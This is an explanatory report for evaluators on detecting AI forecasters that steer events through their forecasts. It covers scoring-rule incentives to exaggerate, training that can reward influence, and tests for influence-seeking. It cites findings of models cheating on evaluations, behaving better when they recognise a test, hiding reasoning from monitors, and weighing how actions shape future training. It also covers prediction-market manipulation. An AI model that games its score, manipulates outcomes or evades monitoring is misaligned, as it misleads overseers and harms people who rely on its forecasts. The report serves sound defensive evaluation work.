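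Xiaoxue He's *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (2026) examines 21 ChatGPT outages from 2023 and 2024 that lasted between 16 minutes and six and a half hours. For each share, the paper compares trading in each five-minute interval of an outage with trading in the same five minutes on the previous five trading days. Private investors traded 5.6% less during outages.

Both papers found that prices moved less during outages, but their explanations differ. Cheng, Lin and Zhao think that investors without ChatGPT had less information to trade on. He's explanation is that ChatGPT gives many people similar advice, which makes them trade in the same direction. Price movements common to all shares shrank by 27.5% during outages and company-specific ones by 12.1%, which fits He's explanation better. He also found that prices tended to rebound within days of heavy selling by private investors, as one would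 expect after an overreaction, and that the rebound was weaker during outages. That difference is significant only at the 10% level, and there is no similar pattern for purchases.

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) report in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that the gap between buying and selling prices widened during Italy's ban on ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, whereas it narrowed during the outages that He studied. A ban that lasts for weeks gives people time to change their habits, so the two kinds of interruption may have different effects. The studies are good evidence that AI advice changes how much people trade, but we don't yet know whether it mainly informs them or mainly coordinates them.

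An outage can have the same effect as sealing an AI forecaster's predictions, because people act without seeing them. The evaluator reruns the system on documents saved before the outage to find out what it would have published, then compares those events with similar ones on ordinary days. This suits outcomes decided within hours, such as the day's sales or a bond auction, because a two-hour outage only delays a forecast about a merger that shareholders will vote on in the autumn.

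Outages are now common enough to use as natural experiments. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* (2026) reports 51 days with serious disruption across four major AI apps in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 6 a year earlier. Anthropic's Claude accounted for 39 of them. If outages had stopped a forecaster from publishing 20 same-day forecasts on each of those 39 days, 780 forecasts would have been sealed by accident. With a correlation of 0.1 between outcomes on the same day, they would be equivalent to about 270 independent forecasts, enough to detect a shift of about 8.5 points.

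The main danger is that outages may not be accidental. One researcher found no sign in OpenAI's incident reports that market conditions had caused them, but a dramatic day in the markets can cause heavy demand, which can bring a service down. An evaluator should check whether anything unusual was already happening before each outage. Users may also switch to a rival system during an outage, which makes the influence look smaller than it is.

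### When the record contains no accident: teachers' expectations

Teachers' expectations predict how well pupils will do, and psychologists have long asked whether this is because teachers judge pupils well or because pupils live up to what teachers expect. The same question applies to AI forecasters. In 1968 Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson published an experiment in which they told teachers at a Californian primary school that certain pupils, whom they had actually picked at random, were about to make rapid progress. A year later, those pupils had gained about 12 IQ points on average and the others about 8, with most of the difference in the two youngest grades. The result became famous as the Pygmalion effect.

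Stephen Raudenbush's 1984 review of 18 such experiments found that the effect faded if teachers had already known their pupils for more than about two weeks, as one would expect if the information given to teachers caused it.

Experiments that give teachers false names on a list do not measure how much teachers' ordinary expectations influence pupils. The psychologist Lee Jussim and others therefore studied real expectations with statistical controls. They measured pupils' earlier marks, test scores and motivation, then calculated how well the teacher's expectation predicted later results among pupils who were similar on these measures. Suppose expectations correlate at 0.60 with later results, and the controls reduce the correlation to 0.15. On this reasoning, at most a quarter of the teachers' predictive power comes from self-fulfilment, and the rest comes from accuracy.

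Jussim and Kent Harber reviewed 35 years of this research in 2005. They concluded that self-fulfilling effects in classrooms are real but typically small, around 0.1 to 0.2 on this scale. They also concluded that teachers' expectations predict pupils' results mainly because the expectations are accurate. They found signs of larger effects among pupils from stigmatised groups.

The controls could leave the 0.15 estimate too high or too low. A teacher may know something that no earlier test recorded, for example that a pupil has started to work hard at home. The estimate then includes some accuracy and overstates self-fulfilment. Earlier marks may also reflect the expectations of earlier teachers, in which case controlling for them removes part of the influence that the researchers want to measure. If the same teacher gives the later mark, he or she may see the performance he or she expected,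 a problem that a standardised test avoids.

An evaluator can in principle control for everything an AI forecaster read, because the documents are on file. But if the system is deterministic, its forecasts then no longer vary, an obstacle that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues described. If the evaluator controls for less, some of the remaining variation will reflect things the forecaster knew. Statistical controls are therefore the weakest of these methods. They are mainly useful for setting a rough upper limit on the forecasts' influence when the evaluator has reason to think the forecaster knew little beyond what the controls cover.

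### Which method suits which record

| What the record contains | What to compare | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Saved documents, and a system whose answers vary between runs | Published forecasts above and below the system's average answer | The reruns cannot find later news |
| Regular updates on many similar cases | Cases in the same state whose last forecasts differed | Old troubles do not persist unseen |
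| A customer who acts above a fixed number | Cases just above and just below it | Forecasts do not pile up on one side |
| Several models or analysts that share the work | Questions that went to optimistic and cautious ones | Chance decided who got which question |
| A change of scale | Forecasts that changed a lot and forecasts that hardly changed | A rival's forecasts did not change as well |
| Outages | Missed forecasts and those from ordinary days | People had to act before service returned |
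| Forecasts, outcomes and background data only | Similar cases with different forecasts | The forecaster had little extra knowledge |

If several rows apply, the evaluator should choose the accident that changed the forecasts people acted on. An evaluator can learn a lot from a cut-off about a fund with a 60% rule, but very little about depositors who read a newspaper headline. If the operator kept only the published numbers and the outcomes, none of these methods will work until it starts storing the other data they need.

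## Test whether the forecaster aims at influence

Records and experiments can show that an AI forecaster's published numbers move events, but not why it chose those numbers. It may have always published its best estimate, or it may have picked numbers for their effect on readers. To find out which, an evaluator has to compare the forecaster's numbers with those an honest forecaster would have published. This comparison doesn't require deciding whether software can have intentions.

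### Accuracy scores reward exaggeration

Suppose a merger responds to a published forecast according to R(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. The honest forecast is the fixed point, 0.6, with an expected Brier loss of 0.24. A forecaster that reports 1.0 makes the merger 80% likely and cuts its expected loss to 0.20. For any forecast p,

expected loss = 0.3 − 0.1p,

so every extra point of exaggeration improves the score, and the best forecast is 20 points too high.

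The logarithmic score has the same defect. A forecaster that reports 100% risks an infinite penalty, but it still does best by reporting about 82%, after which the merger has a 71% chance. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that every proper scoring rule has this defect. For each rule, there are response functions under which exactly one forecast would be accurate, but the forecaster could score better by reporting a different one. If a smooth response function is chosen at random, a best-scoring forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never correct.

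A small exaggeration can lower the forecaster's expected loss because it adds little error and makes the outcome more certain. If the forecaster raises its number from the fixed point of 60% to 61%, the merger's probability rises to 60.5%. The half-point error adds 0.000025 to the expected Brier loss, while the greater certainty subtracts 0.001025. Under the Brier loss, this incentive disappears only if the forecast has no influence or the fixed point is exactly 50%.

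The temptation is small when influence is small. Under the Brier loss, Oesterheld and colleagues' bound implies that the best-scoring forecast is wrong by at most

steepest slope of R × distance of the forecast from 50%.

If raising the forecast by one percentage point changes the event's probability by at most a tenth of a point, a forecaster that aims only to maximize its score will be at most 4 points away from the true probability when it reports 90%. Such an error is easy to mistake for ordinary overconfidence.

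Scores also favour some honest forecasts over others. At a fixed point p, the expected loss is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at 0.9 and 0.25 at 0.5, so a forecaster that could make either number come true would score better by choosing 0.9. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. The 10% and 90% forecasts both have an expected loss of 0.09, so the score gives the AI no reason to prefer the one that makes a run unlikely. If the AI may also exaggerate, its best forecast under their response function is 100%, which makes the probability of a run about 95% and the expected loss 0.054.

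*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives a medical example. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Some patients have a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. The best-scoring prediction for them is exactly 70%, which is just low enough that they don't get the extra care. Its expected loss is 0.13, whereas any prediction that triggers the care has an expected loss of at least 0.41.

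### When training creates the aim

A reward for influence matters only if something makes the forecaster respond to it. Training on past questions doesn't directly reward influence. If shareholders voted on a merger in 2024, a forecast made during training in 2026 can't change the vote, so exaggeration only worsens the model's score. A developer introduces the reward by publishing forecasts, waiting for the outcomes and using the scores to train the model further.

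Even then, much depends on the training method. A model that moves its forecast to the frequency it last observed will settle at the honest 60% in the merger example, just as Morgenstern's revisions settled at a fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several methods that take each outcome as given also lead to fixed points. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, tries out different outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more common. If a model publishes 60% for some of these mergers and 100% for others, the forecasts of 100% will score better on average, so training will make them more common even if the model has learned nothing about shareholders.

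The operator can have the same effect by choosing between versions of a model. Suppose one version always forecasts 60% for such mergers and another always forecasts 100%, and each publishes forecasts on a separate set of 100 mergers. The exaggerating version will have the better score about five times in six. An operator who keeps the version with the better score will usually keep that one, without intending to reward influence.

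Training on past questions is not a complete safeguard either. Hudson points out that a model trained on historical data may learn a general habit of seeking good scores, then apply it where its forecasts have influence. A model that searches for the forecast with the best expected score could also learn how its own output affects events. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that researchers who study performative prediction look for models that do well on the data they themselves bring about, so some developers may even want a model to use its influence.

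AI researchers argued about this before language models could forecast well. Hudson credits Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke with first raising the concern about predictive AI, in 2017. In Abram Demski's short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019), a company builds a machine meant only to predict, and people argue about whether it will learn to make self-fulfilling prophecies. One reassuring argument is that training only corrects the machine's errors. A more worrying one is that the machine may work like a prediction market inside, where traders can profit by bringing about what they have bet on.

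A forecaster can push events to an extreme just by correcting its errors. Suppose a donor plans to give a charity £1 million, but first asks the charity to predict the gift and then gives £1 more than the prediction, up to £2 million. The only correct prediction is £2 million. If a forecaster corrects its error after each of many such gifts, its predictions will rise by £1 at a time until they reach that figure. Armstrong calls such predictions self-confirming, and this one is £1 million more than the donor had planned to give. The forecaster never chose a number for its effect on the gift, so an evaluator should not treat an extreme forecast that comes true as proof that the forecaster aims at influence.

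### Unit tests for training methods

An evaluator with access to the training method can use a very simple environment to test whether the method produces influence-seeking. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, built two such environments, which they called unit tests after the small checks programmers run on pieces of code. They called an incentive *present* if influence would improve performance, *revealed* if the training method would teach a sufficiently capable learner to use it, and *pursued* if the learner does use it. In a very simple environment, a learner should pursue any incentive that the training method reveals. If the environment is complicated, the evaluator may not know whether the learner ignored the incentive or failed to work out how to exploit it.

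In one prediction test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best honest prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. The learner can therefore give up some accuracy now to make later numbers easier to predict.

In the other test, a learner plays a game against its own past choice. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its reward in the next round by a full point. The learner's assigned goal is to maximise only the current reward, so it should never cooperate, and it fails the test if it cooperates most of the time.

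Ordinary training methods passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. They did not change the measure of success, but large populations often failed. A learner that acted to improve its next round had a better score by the time the worst were replaced, so its behavior spread.

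One method, Q-learning, failed even without such selection. It estimates the value of each action from experience, and in three of five runs of the game it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. Because it tended to repeat its last action, it was usually cooperating again when the reward for its earlier cooperation arrived, and it credited the reward to the current action instead of the earlier one.

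Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site that predicts which articles its users will click. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. This extra change appeared only in systems that were more than 60% accurate. If the pattern holds elsewhere, evaluators will need to repeat such tests as forecasters improve, but the result comes from a single small simulation.

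An evaluator could adapt the prediction test by repeating the forecaster's training on invented questions, where one particular forecast makes later questions easier. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. This may help explain a failure if the trait measured is, for example, a tendency to exaggerate forecasts that have readers.

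### Ask for published and sealed forecasts

An evaluator can test a finished forecaster even if the developer reveals nothing about its training. The evaluator gives the system the same question and documents in separate sessions, changing only one line, which states whether the forecast will be published or sealed. In an experiment with random sealing, by contrast, the system must not know which forecasts will be sealed.

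An honest forecaster should often give one probability if its forecast will be sealed and another if it will be published. In the earlier merger example, where R(p) = 0.3 + 0.6p, the honest answers are 60% if sealed and 75%, the fixed point, if published. A system that answers 60% and 90% has therefore exaggerated its published forecast by 15 points, not the full 30-point gap between its answers.

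To calculate the honest shift, the evaluator needs an estimate of R, which can come from an experiment with real readers or from the system itself. To get it from the system, the evaluator asks in further sealed sessions how likely the merger would be if the system published 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. Suppose the answers are 42%, 54%, 66% and 78%. On the line through these points, the merger is 75% likely if the system publishes 75%, and 84% likely if it publishes 90%. A published forecast of 90% would then contradict the system's own estimates of how readers react. But AI systems have done relatively badly on conditional questions like these, so a single contradiction may only be a mistake.

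The test can be run without waiting for outcomes. If repeated runs on the same question typically differ from their average by 5 points, and the exaggeration is similar across questions, about 100 questions are enough to detect an average exaggeration of 2 points. At $8 a forecast, the 200 forecasts, two for each question, would cost $1,600, plus the cost of estimating R.

A system may exaggerate because it is overconfident, so exaggeration alone doesn't show that it aims at influence. The evaluator should also include questions that readers can't affect, such as next month's rainfall, and questions where readers act against the forecast. Suppose each extra point in a traffic forecast lowers the chance of a jam by a quarter of a point, so that R(p) = 1 − 0.25p. The honest forecast is 80%, but 75% scores best because it keeps more drivers on the road and makes the jam slightly more certain.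 A forecaster that tries to maximize its score would exaggerate some forecasts and play down others.

| Forecaster | Readers push the event towards a high forecast | Readers push the event away from a high forecast | Readers have no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Publishes the fixed point | Publishes the fixed point | Gives the same number either way |
| Overconfident | Too high | Too high | Too high, even when sealed |
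| Pursues its score | Too high | Too low | Gives the same number either way |
| Wants to prevent the event | Too low | Too high | Gives the same number either way |

The evaluator should leave out questions on which any published number would be wrong, as in the Covid-19 example from Boeken and colleagues. Those questions have no honest answer to compare the forecaster's answer with.

A more serious problem is that the system may recognise the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in an environment designed to tempt it to, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice describes this work as very tentative, but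 the drop for Fable 5.2 is large. The line about publication should therefore look like a routine instruction from the operator, and the evaluator should check that the system gives similar published forecasts in the test and in ordinary use.

### Vary the size of the audience

A two-way comparison can miss a forecaster that exaggerates only when it has a lot of influence. The evaluator can also vary the audience size in the prompt, from one analyst to ten million readers, and see whether the forecast changes.

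The easiest questions to interpret are those where the honest answer does not depend on the audience. Suppose a merger has a 60% chance with no readers, and readers pull it towards whatever number they see, so that R(p) = 0.6 + s(p − 0.6). The slope s grows with the audience, but the honest forecast is always 60%. Minimising the expected Brier loss gives these forecasts:

| Slope s | Honest forecast | Best-scoring forecast |
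|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 61% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 63% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 68% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 100% |

The exaggeration grows slowly at first and then very quickly as the audience gets larger, so an evaluator who tested only small audiences might find an error of 1 point and approve a system that would report 100% to a large one. If the forecasts rise with the audience, the evaluator should repeat the test with an equally large audience that cannot affect the outcome, such as ten million readers in a country where nobody owns shares in either company. If the system still exaggerates, it is responding to publicity rather than influence.

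Comparing past forecasts for large and small audiences is much less reliable. Questions that attract many readers tend to be about dramatic events, which forecasters may exaggerate for reasons unrelated to influence.

### Replay a simulated world

An evaluator sees each real merger or bank failure happen only once and has to estimate R from many different cases, but can restart a computer game from the same point as often as necessary. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is using *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, to study whether AI systems can make causal forecasts. The researchers load a saved game, change only one thing and see how the outcomes differ. Replaying one saved game many times shows the range of possible outcomes.

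The institute aims to measure skill at causal questions, but the same method could test for influence-seeking. Suppose AI players run the countries in the game and read a forecaster's bulletins. The evaluator saves the game at turn 100 and asks the forecaster how likely it is that one country will attack another by turn 150. The evaluator then replays the game from that point 200 times with no bulletin and 200 times with each bulletin from 10% to 90%, in steps of 10 percentage points. From these 2,000 replays, the evaluator can estimate the sealed probability and nine points on the response function, each to within about 7 percentage points. The evaluator can then check whether the forecaster's own bulletin is closer to the fixed point or to the best-scoring number.

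A developer could also let the forecaster learn from its scores over thousands of games and check whether its bulletins drift away from the fixed point. If they do, the developer would know before anyone uses the training method on real banks that it rewards influence.

The game's players may trust a bulletin far more or less than depositors trust a newspaper, so the measured R is weak evidence about real readers. A forecaster may also behave differently if it recognises that it is in a game. Alexander thinks the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting may be similar in the game and in the real world. This is plausible, but nobody has yet shown it for influence-seeking.

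### What studies of language models have found

No published study appears to have directly tested whether a language model changes its forecasts to influence events. Hudson and Krueger and colleagues worked with toy models. The evidence on language models comes from other kinds of tasks.

Current models pursue scores in ways their developers did not intend. The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models before their release, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of its capability tests. Some models got credit for difficult tasks by exploiting the task or its environment. Changing an event to match a forecast would be a similar shortcut, but unlike exploiting a loophole in a coding test, it depends on readers reacting to the forecast. The finding makes influence-seeking more plausible but doesn't show how common it is.

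A model that deliberately chose numbers for their effect would also need to predict how people react. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) tested how well four language models, including GPT-4o, could predict how far conversations with a manipulative AI would shift people's beliefs. On a 100-point scale, their predictions for individuals typically missed by 20 to 22 points, but these errors largely cancelled out, leaving each model's average error below 3 points. The average error matters more for a public forecaster, because a merger vote depends on the combined reaction of many shareholders. The models tested are also old by the standards of late 2026. A forecaster whose training has rewarded influence may not need this skill at all, as the simple learners in the unit tests show.

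Asking the forecaster about its aims reveals little. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) measured how models behaved in nine kinds of test, such as whether they lied or gave in to pressure, and asked them to predict their own behaviour. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04, rising to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items. Their predictions about capable AI agents in general matched their own behaviour just as well, with a correlation of 0.28. A forecaster that denies seeking influence is therefore mostly reporting how it expects AI systems to behave, with a bias towards the flattering answer.

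### Weigh the written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an evaluator can search it for signs that the forecaster aims at influence. An honest forecaster will also write about its readers, because it has to predict their reactions to find the fixed point, the probability that stays accurate once published. "Shareholders will gain confidence, so the probability after publication is 75%" is good forecasting. "The probability is 75%, but 90% would make the merger more certain and improve my score" is evidence of aiming at influence, particularly if the forecaster then publishes 90%.

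Models can consider the later effects of their output without being asked. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) studied transcripts of the Chinese language model GLM-5.3 at the safety organisation Apollo Research. The model occasionally reasoned about how its present actions would shape future models through training, even in environments that did not mention training. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that this habit came from reinforcement learning, in which the model had learned to reason about what its training would reward. Although the transcripts do not concern forecasts, they show that a current model can consider the effects of its output beyond its immediate task, which a forecaster would have to do to aim deliberately at influence.

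Reasoning that contains no such passage is weaker evidence, and it is getting weaker. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) found that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are deteriorating. The full technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are deteriorating faster than the institute had expected.

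The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that, according to the institute, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. A good student needs much less than 6 minutes to work out that 0.3 − 0.1p is smallest when p is 1, so a capable forecaster could exaggerate without leaving a trace in its written reasoning.

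Recent models have also become better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures on how often it happens in normal use.

Visible reasoning can also be hard to interpret. OpenAI found that, after a long period of reinforcement learning, one of its models sometimes reasoned so elaborately about what a test would reward that researchers could not tell whether it thought it was being tested or trained.

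Rein (2026), however, observes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that recent incidents, including some in which AI systems hacked other companies, left plenty of evidence in reasoning and logs. Rein concludes that current systems are still fairly bad at hiding misconduct, but advises investigators to treat everything a possibly hostile system writes as untrusted. A forecaster's reasoning is therefore worth reading, and a passage that weighs how a number would affect the score deserves serious attention. If the reasoning looks innocent but published forecasts go beyond the honest shift and do so more as the audience's power grows, the evaluator should trust the pattern in the forecasts over the reasoning.

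## Check what the forecaster and its operator do besides forecasting

An AI forecaster can steer an event without anyone reading its forecast if it, or the company that runs it, can act on the event directly. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 400 mergers an 80% chance, and its operator also runs a fund that owns shares in the companies. Without the fund's votes, 60% of the mergers would go through. The fund votes for all of them, which raises the figure to 78%. An evaluator who publishes a random half of the forecasts and seals the rest will find that about 156 of 200 mergers go through in each group, so the comparison won't reveal the fund's influence.

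The experiment finds no influence because publishing the forecasts really had no effect. The probability of each merger is the sum of three parts:

probability = what it would be anyway + effect of publication + effect of other actions.

Sealing forecasts at random removes only the effect of publishing them. Watching prices for half an hour after publication can also miss the effect of the fund's votes, which may come weeks later. Those votes even make the sealed forecasts look like good foresight, by cutting their expected Brier loss from 0.28 to 0.172.

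Hiding sealed forecasts from the operator's staff is not enough if the AI system itself can send emails or place orders. If the operator cooperates, the evaluator can randomly choose which forecasts to publish and, separately, which questions the system and its operator may act on. With 100 mergers in each of the four resulting groups, both comparisons are still between two sets of 200 mergers. In the example, about 156 of the 200 mergers would go through where the fund may vote, and about 120 of the 200 where it may not. If the operator refuses, the evaluator has to examine what the operator and the system did.

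### Why a bet is a reason to interfere

Some companies let employees bet on questions such as whether a project will finish on time. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, analysed what happens when the employees can also affect the project. Those who bet on success have a reason to help it, and those who bet against it have a reason to get in the way. In the model, each trader can pay to push the outcome up or down:

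log-odds of success = trader's initial log-odds + evidence + sum of everyone's pushes,

where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). A trader pushes up after betting on success and down after betting on failure.

The two sides usually cancel out only in part. Suppose two equally cautious traders put the chance of success at 40% and 10%, which in the model gives a market price of about 21%. Each trader pushes harder the further the price is from their own estimate. The optimist's gap is about 19 points and the pessimist's is about 11, so the optimist pushes harder, about 1.6 times as hard if the cost of pushing rises with the square of the push.

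Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that two traders who can both influence a project push it towards success when the price is below 50% and towards failure when the price is above 50%. Betting therefore makes the outcome less certain, whereas a forecaster that wants a good accuracy score gains by making it more certain. The result depends on both traders being able to interfere, because if the operator is the only trader who can influence the event, no other trader can counteract it.

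Outcome manipulation is different from price manipulation, in which someone trades to shift the market price because other people base decisions on it. An evaluator should check for both, since a forecaster could cite a price it had moved as evidence for its own forecast.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Several bettors on Polymarket, a prediction market, seem to have interfered with the source that settles a bet, which is often easier than changing the event. One of these sources was apparently a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris. According to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026), a trader bet $119 that the temperature on 15 April would pass 64°F, and made a profit of $21,398 when the sensor recorded a sudden spike. No other weather station in the area recorded the spike, and the bet was 20 times the trader's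 usual size.

The French weather service, Météo-France, inspected the station and then complained to the police about tampering, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, describes successful bets on unexpected spikes on two occasions that month. The police were still investigating when these reports appeared. The evidence of tampering is strong, but only the timing and size of the bet connect the trader to the tampering. Polymarket has since switched to a sensor at another airport.

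The betting site Polymarket used a map published by the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, to settle a bet on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by mid-November 2025. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reported that someone had added a false Russian advance to the map around the time Polymarket settled the bet. According to the magazine Responsible Statecraft, the edit was gone by the next morning, after Polymarket had paid the winners.

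ISW (2025) admitted that the edit was "unauthorized and unapproved" and apologised, but did not mention betting. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua reported that ISW had removed an employee's name from its website, and that unnamed sources said he had been fired. The edit was clearly false, but these reports do not prove that whoever made it had money on the bet.

In March 2026, bettors tried to intimidate a journalist into changing a report. Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent, had written that an Iranian missile had landed on open ground in Israel on 10 March. Polymarket users had bet on whether a missile would strike the country that day. In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket*, Fabian describes death threats demanding that he rewrite the story. The Washington Post (2026) reviewed one of the messages, which gave him 90 minutes to "update the lie". Fabian refused to change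 the story. CTech's *I knew I had reported accurately and would not change it* reports that $23 million was at stake and that Polymarket blocked the accounts responsible.

Traders may also have changed the event itself. Polymarket offers five-minute contracts on the price of bitcoin. The research firm Four Pillars explains that an external data feed settles them, so a small price movement near the deadline can decide a contract when bitcoin is close to its opening price. Bulusu (2026), in *Prediction markets can be manipulative with shorter trading horizons, study finds*, reports that researchers from Stanford and Singapore Management University found unusual bitcoin trading just as these contracts settled. This is statistical evidence of manipulation, and it doesn't prove that any particular trader manipulated the price. Some of the trading could also come from people who buy or sell bitcoin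 to limit their losses on the contracts.

None of these reports identifies an AI system as the culprit. The closest warnings come from companies that sell protection against online abuse. Alethea's *Manufactured Odds* (2026) describes networks of low-quality AI content that spread false stories tied to active markets, which mainly changes what traders believe. Castle points out that bots could inflate a song's ranking to win a bet on it, which would change the source that settles the bet. Current AI systems can send messages and run code, and some have hacked other companies, so an AI forecaster could plausibly do what these bettors did.

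### Foresight, inside information and manipulation

A large profit doesn't show how a trader earned it. *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that an American soldier faces charges over bets on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and that the bets turned $33,000 into more than $400,000. In principle, an outsider who judged the situation well could have made the same bets. So could someone who had heard about the plan, or someone with the power to order the capture and so make the bets come true.

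| | Foresight | Inside information | Outcome manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the result have been the same without the trader? | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Can a rerun on public documents reproduce the forecast? | Usually | Usually not | Usually not |
| Where do the wins tend to occur? | Across unrelated questions | Around one employer or source | Where the trader has power or access |

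Inside information makes a forecaster accurate without changing the event, so using it is not steering, but the accuracy will disappear when the forecaster loses its source. *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (Tupikova, 2026) describes bets that appear to have used inside information, since auditors often see a company's results before the public does. The charges are unproven.

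Long shots are particularly hard to judge. In October 2026, Scripps News' *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump's next press secretary* reported that Kalshi was examining a handful of small winning bets. The bettors may have known something or been lucky. If 500 people each make a different bet with a 1% chance of winning, about five will win by luck alone. An evaluator who sees only the winning bets cannot tell luck from knowledge, so they need to see the losing bets too.

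AI traders are easier to judge in this respect if their operators release full records. Astral Codex Ten attributes profits like Preseen's on Kalshi partly to speed and diligence, since an AI system can bet on hundreds of markets a week, while a human may need hours to find and analyse one. Gains spread over many unrelated markets would suggest foresight, because hardly anyone could manipulate them all. But a few bets can produce most of the profit, so the evaluator should check whether the system would still have made money without its ten best trades.

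### Records to inspect

**Market positions.** The evaluator needs a record of every trade by the operator, its staff and the system, and the times when the system finished and published each forecast. An operator that trusts its forecaster will naturally buy just after a forecast is ready, which is ordinary trading even if the price later rises. The trade becomes suspicious if someone connected to the operator then does something that could affect the event or its settlement source.

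A bet can also be a hedge, which offsets a possible loss elsewhere. Suppose an operator will receive $100,000 from its contracts if a merger fails, but will lose $80,000 on its shares in the company. Failure would leave it only $20,000 better off than success, so raising the chance of failure by 10 percentage points is worth $2,000 to it. Without the shares, the same increase would be worth $10,000. The evaluator should compare the operator's net gain, here $2,000, with the expense of interfering and the risk of getting caught.

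**Tool calls and messages.** An AI agent acts by calling tools, such as those for sending email, running code or placing orders. The operator should keep a complete log of these calls, including those of any subagents, where the agent can't edit it. The evaluator can then compare a sample of the log with records from the email provider or the exchange. Legitimate research can look like interference, such as when an agent asks a company whether its product launch is on schedule. The evaluator can help distinguish them by checking whether the message would make equal sense if the agent had made the opposite forecast. "Is the launch still planned for March?" makes equal sense whether the agent forecasts a delay or not. "Your investors expect you to delay the launch" makes more sense if the agent has forecast a delay.

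Some customers' software may act on a forecast without anyone reading it, which can create a commitment effect. If twelve funds each own 1% of a company and all vote as the forecaster predicts, together they control 12% of the votes. Sealing the forecast fails if the forecaster's data feed still sends it to these customers. The evaluator needs delivery logs, the rules the customers' software follows and the times of their orders. Customers may also act alike because they have read the same news, so the evaluator should check whether they acted before the forecast arrived and whether similar investors who don't subscribe did the same.

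An evaluator can learn which events the operator has power over from its shareholdings, loans, contracts and staff members' outside jobs. The amount of power matters less than how close the decision is. An investor with 3% of the votes can rescue a merger that would otherwise lose narrowly, but not one that would lose by a wide margin. Large investors also vote for reasons unrelated to forecasts, so the evaluator can compare the operator's vote with its votes on similar mergers that it had neither forecast nor bet on.

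**Access to the settlement source.** For each question, the evaluator should find out who can edit the source or physically reach it, and obtain its edit history or raw readings. Sensor failures and legitimate map corrections can look like tampering. A second, independent source helps to identify a false reading, as the other weather stations did in Paris, but it does not show who was responsible. Traders can also profit without touching the source by noticing that the settlement rules differ from what most people think the question means. The Astral Codex Ten article describes this as a more serious everyday problem than threats against journalists.

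### What the rules forbid

Evaluators cannot assume that regulators already prevent an operator from trading on its own unpublished forecasts. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission oversees American prediction markets, and its main anti-fraud provision, Rule 180.1, forbids deception but not every trade based on private information. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a trade is generally unlawful only if the trader obtained or used confidential information deceptively, in breach of a duty to the information's source. An operator would therefore not normally break this rule just by trading on its own forecasts.

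An operator that trades on events it can influence may face separate legal problems. In February 2026, the CFTC's enforcement staff warned that trading by someone with "direct or indirect influence" over an outcome can violate exchange rules or federal law, according to Gibson Dunn's *The CFTC Advises Prediction Market Users* (2026). The law firm Katten reports that the warning drew on two cases in which Kalshi had disciplined traders who allegedly knew the outcome in advance because they could control it or had learned it. It is unclear whether affecting events only through published forecasts counts as "indirect influence."

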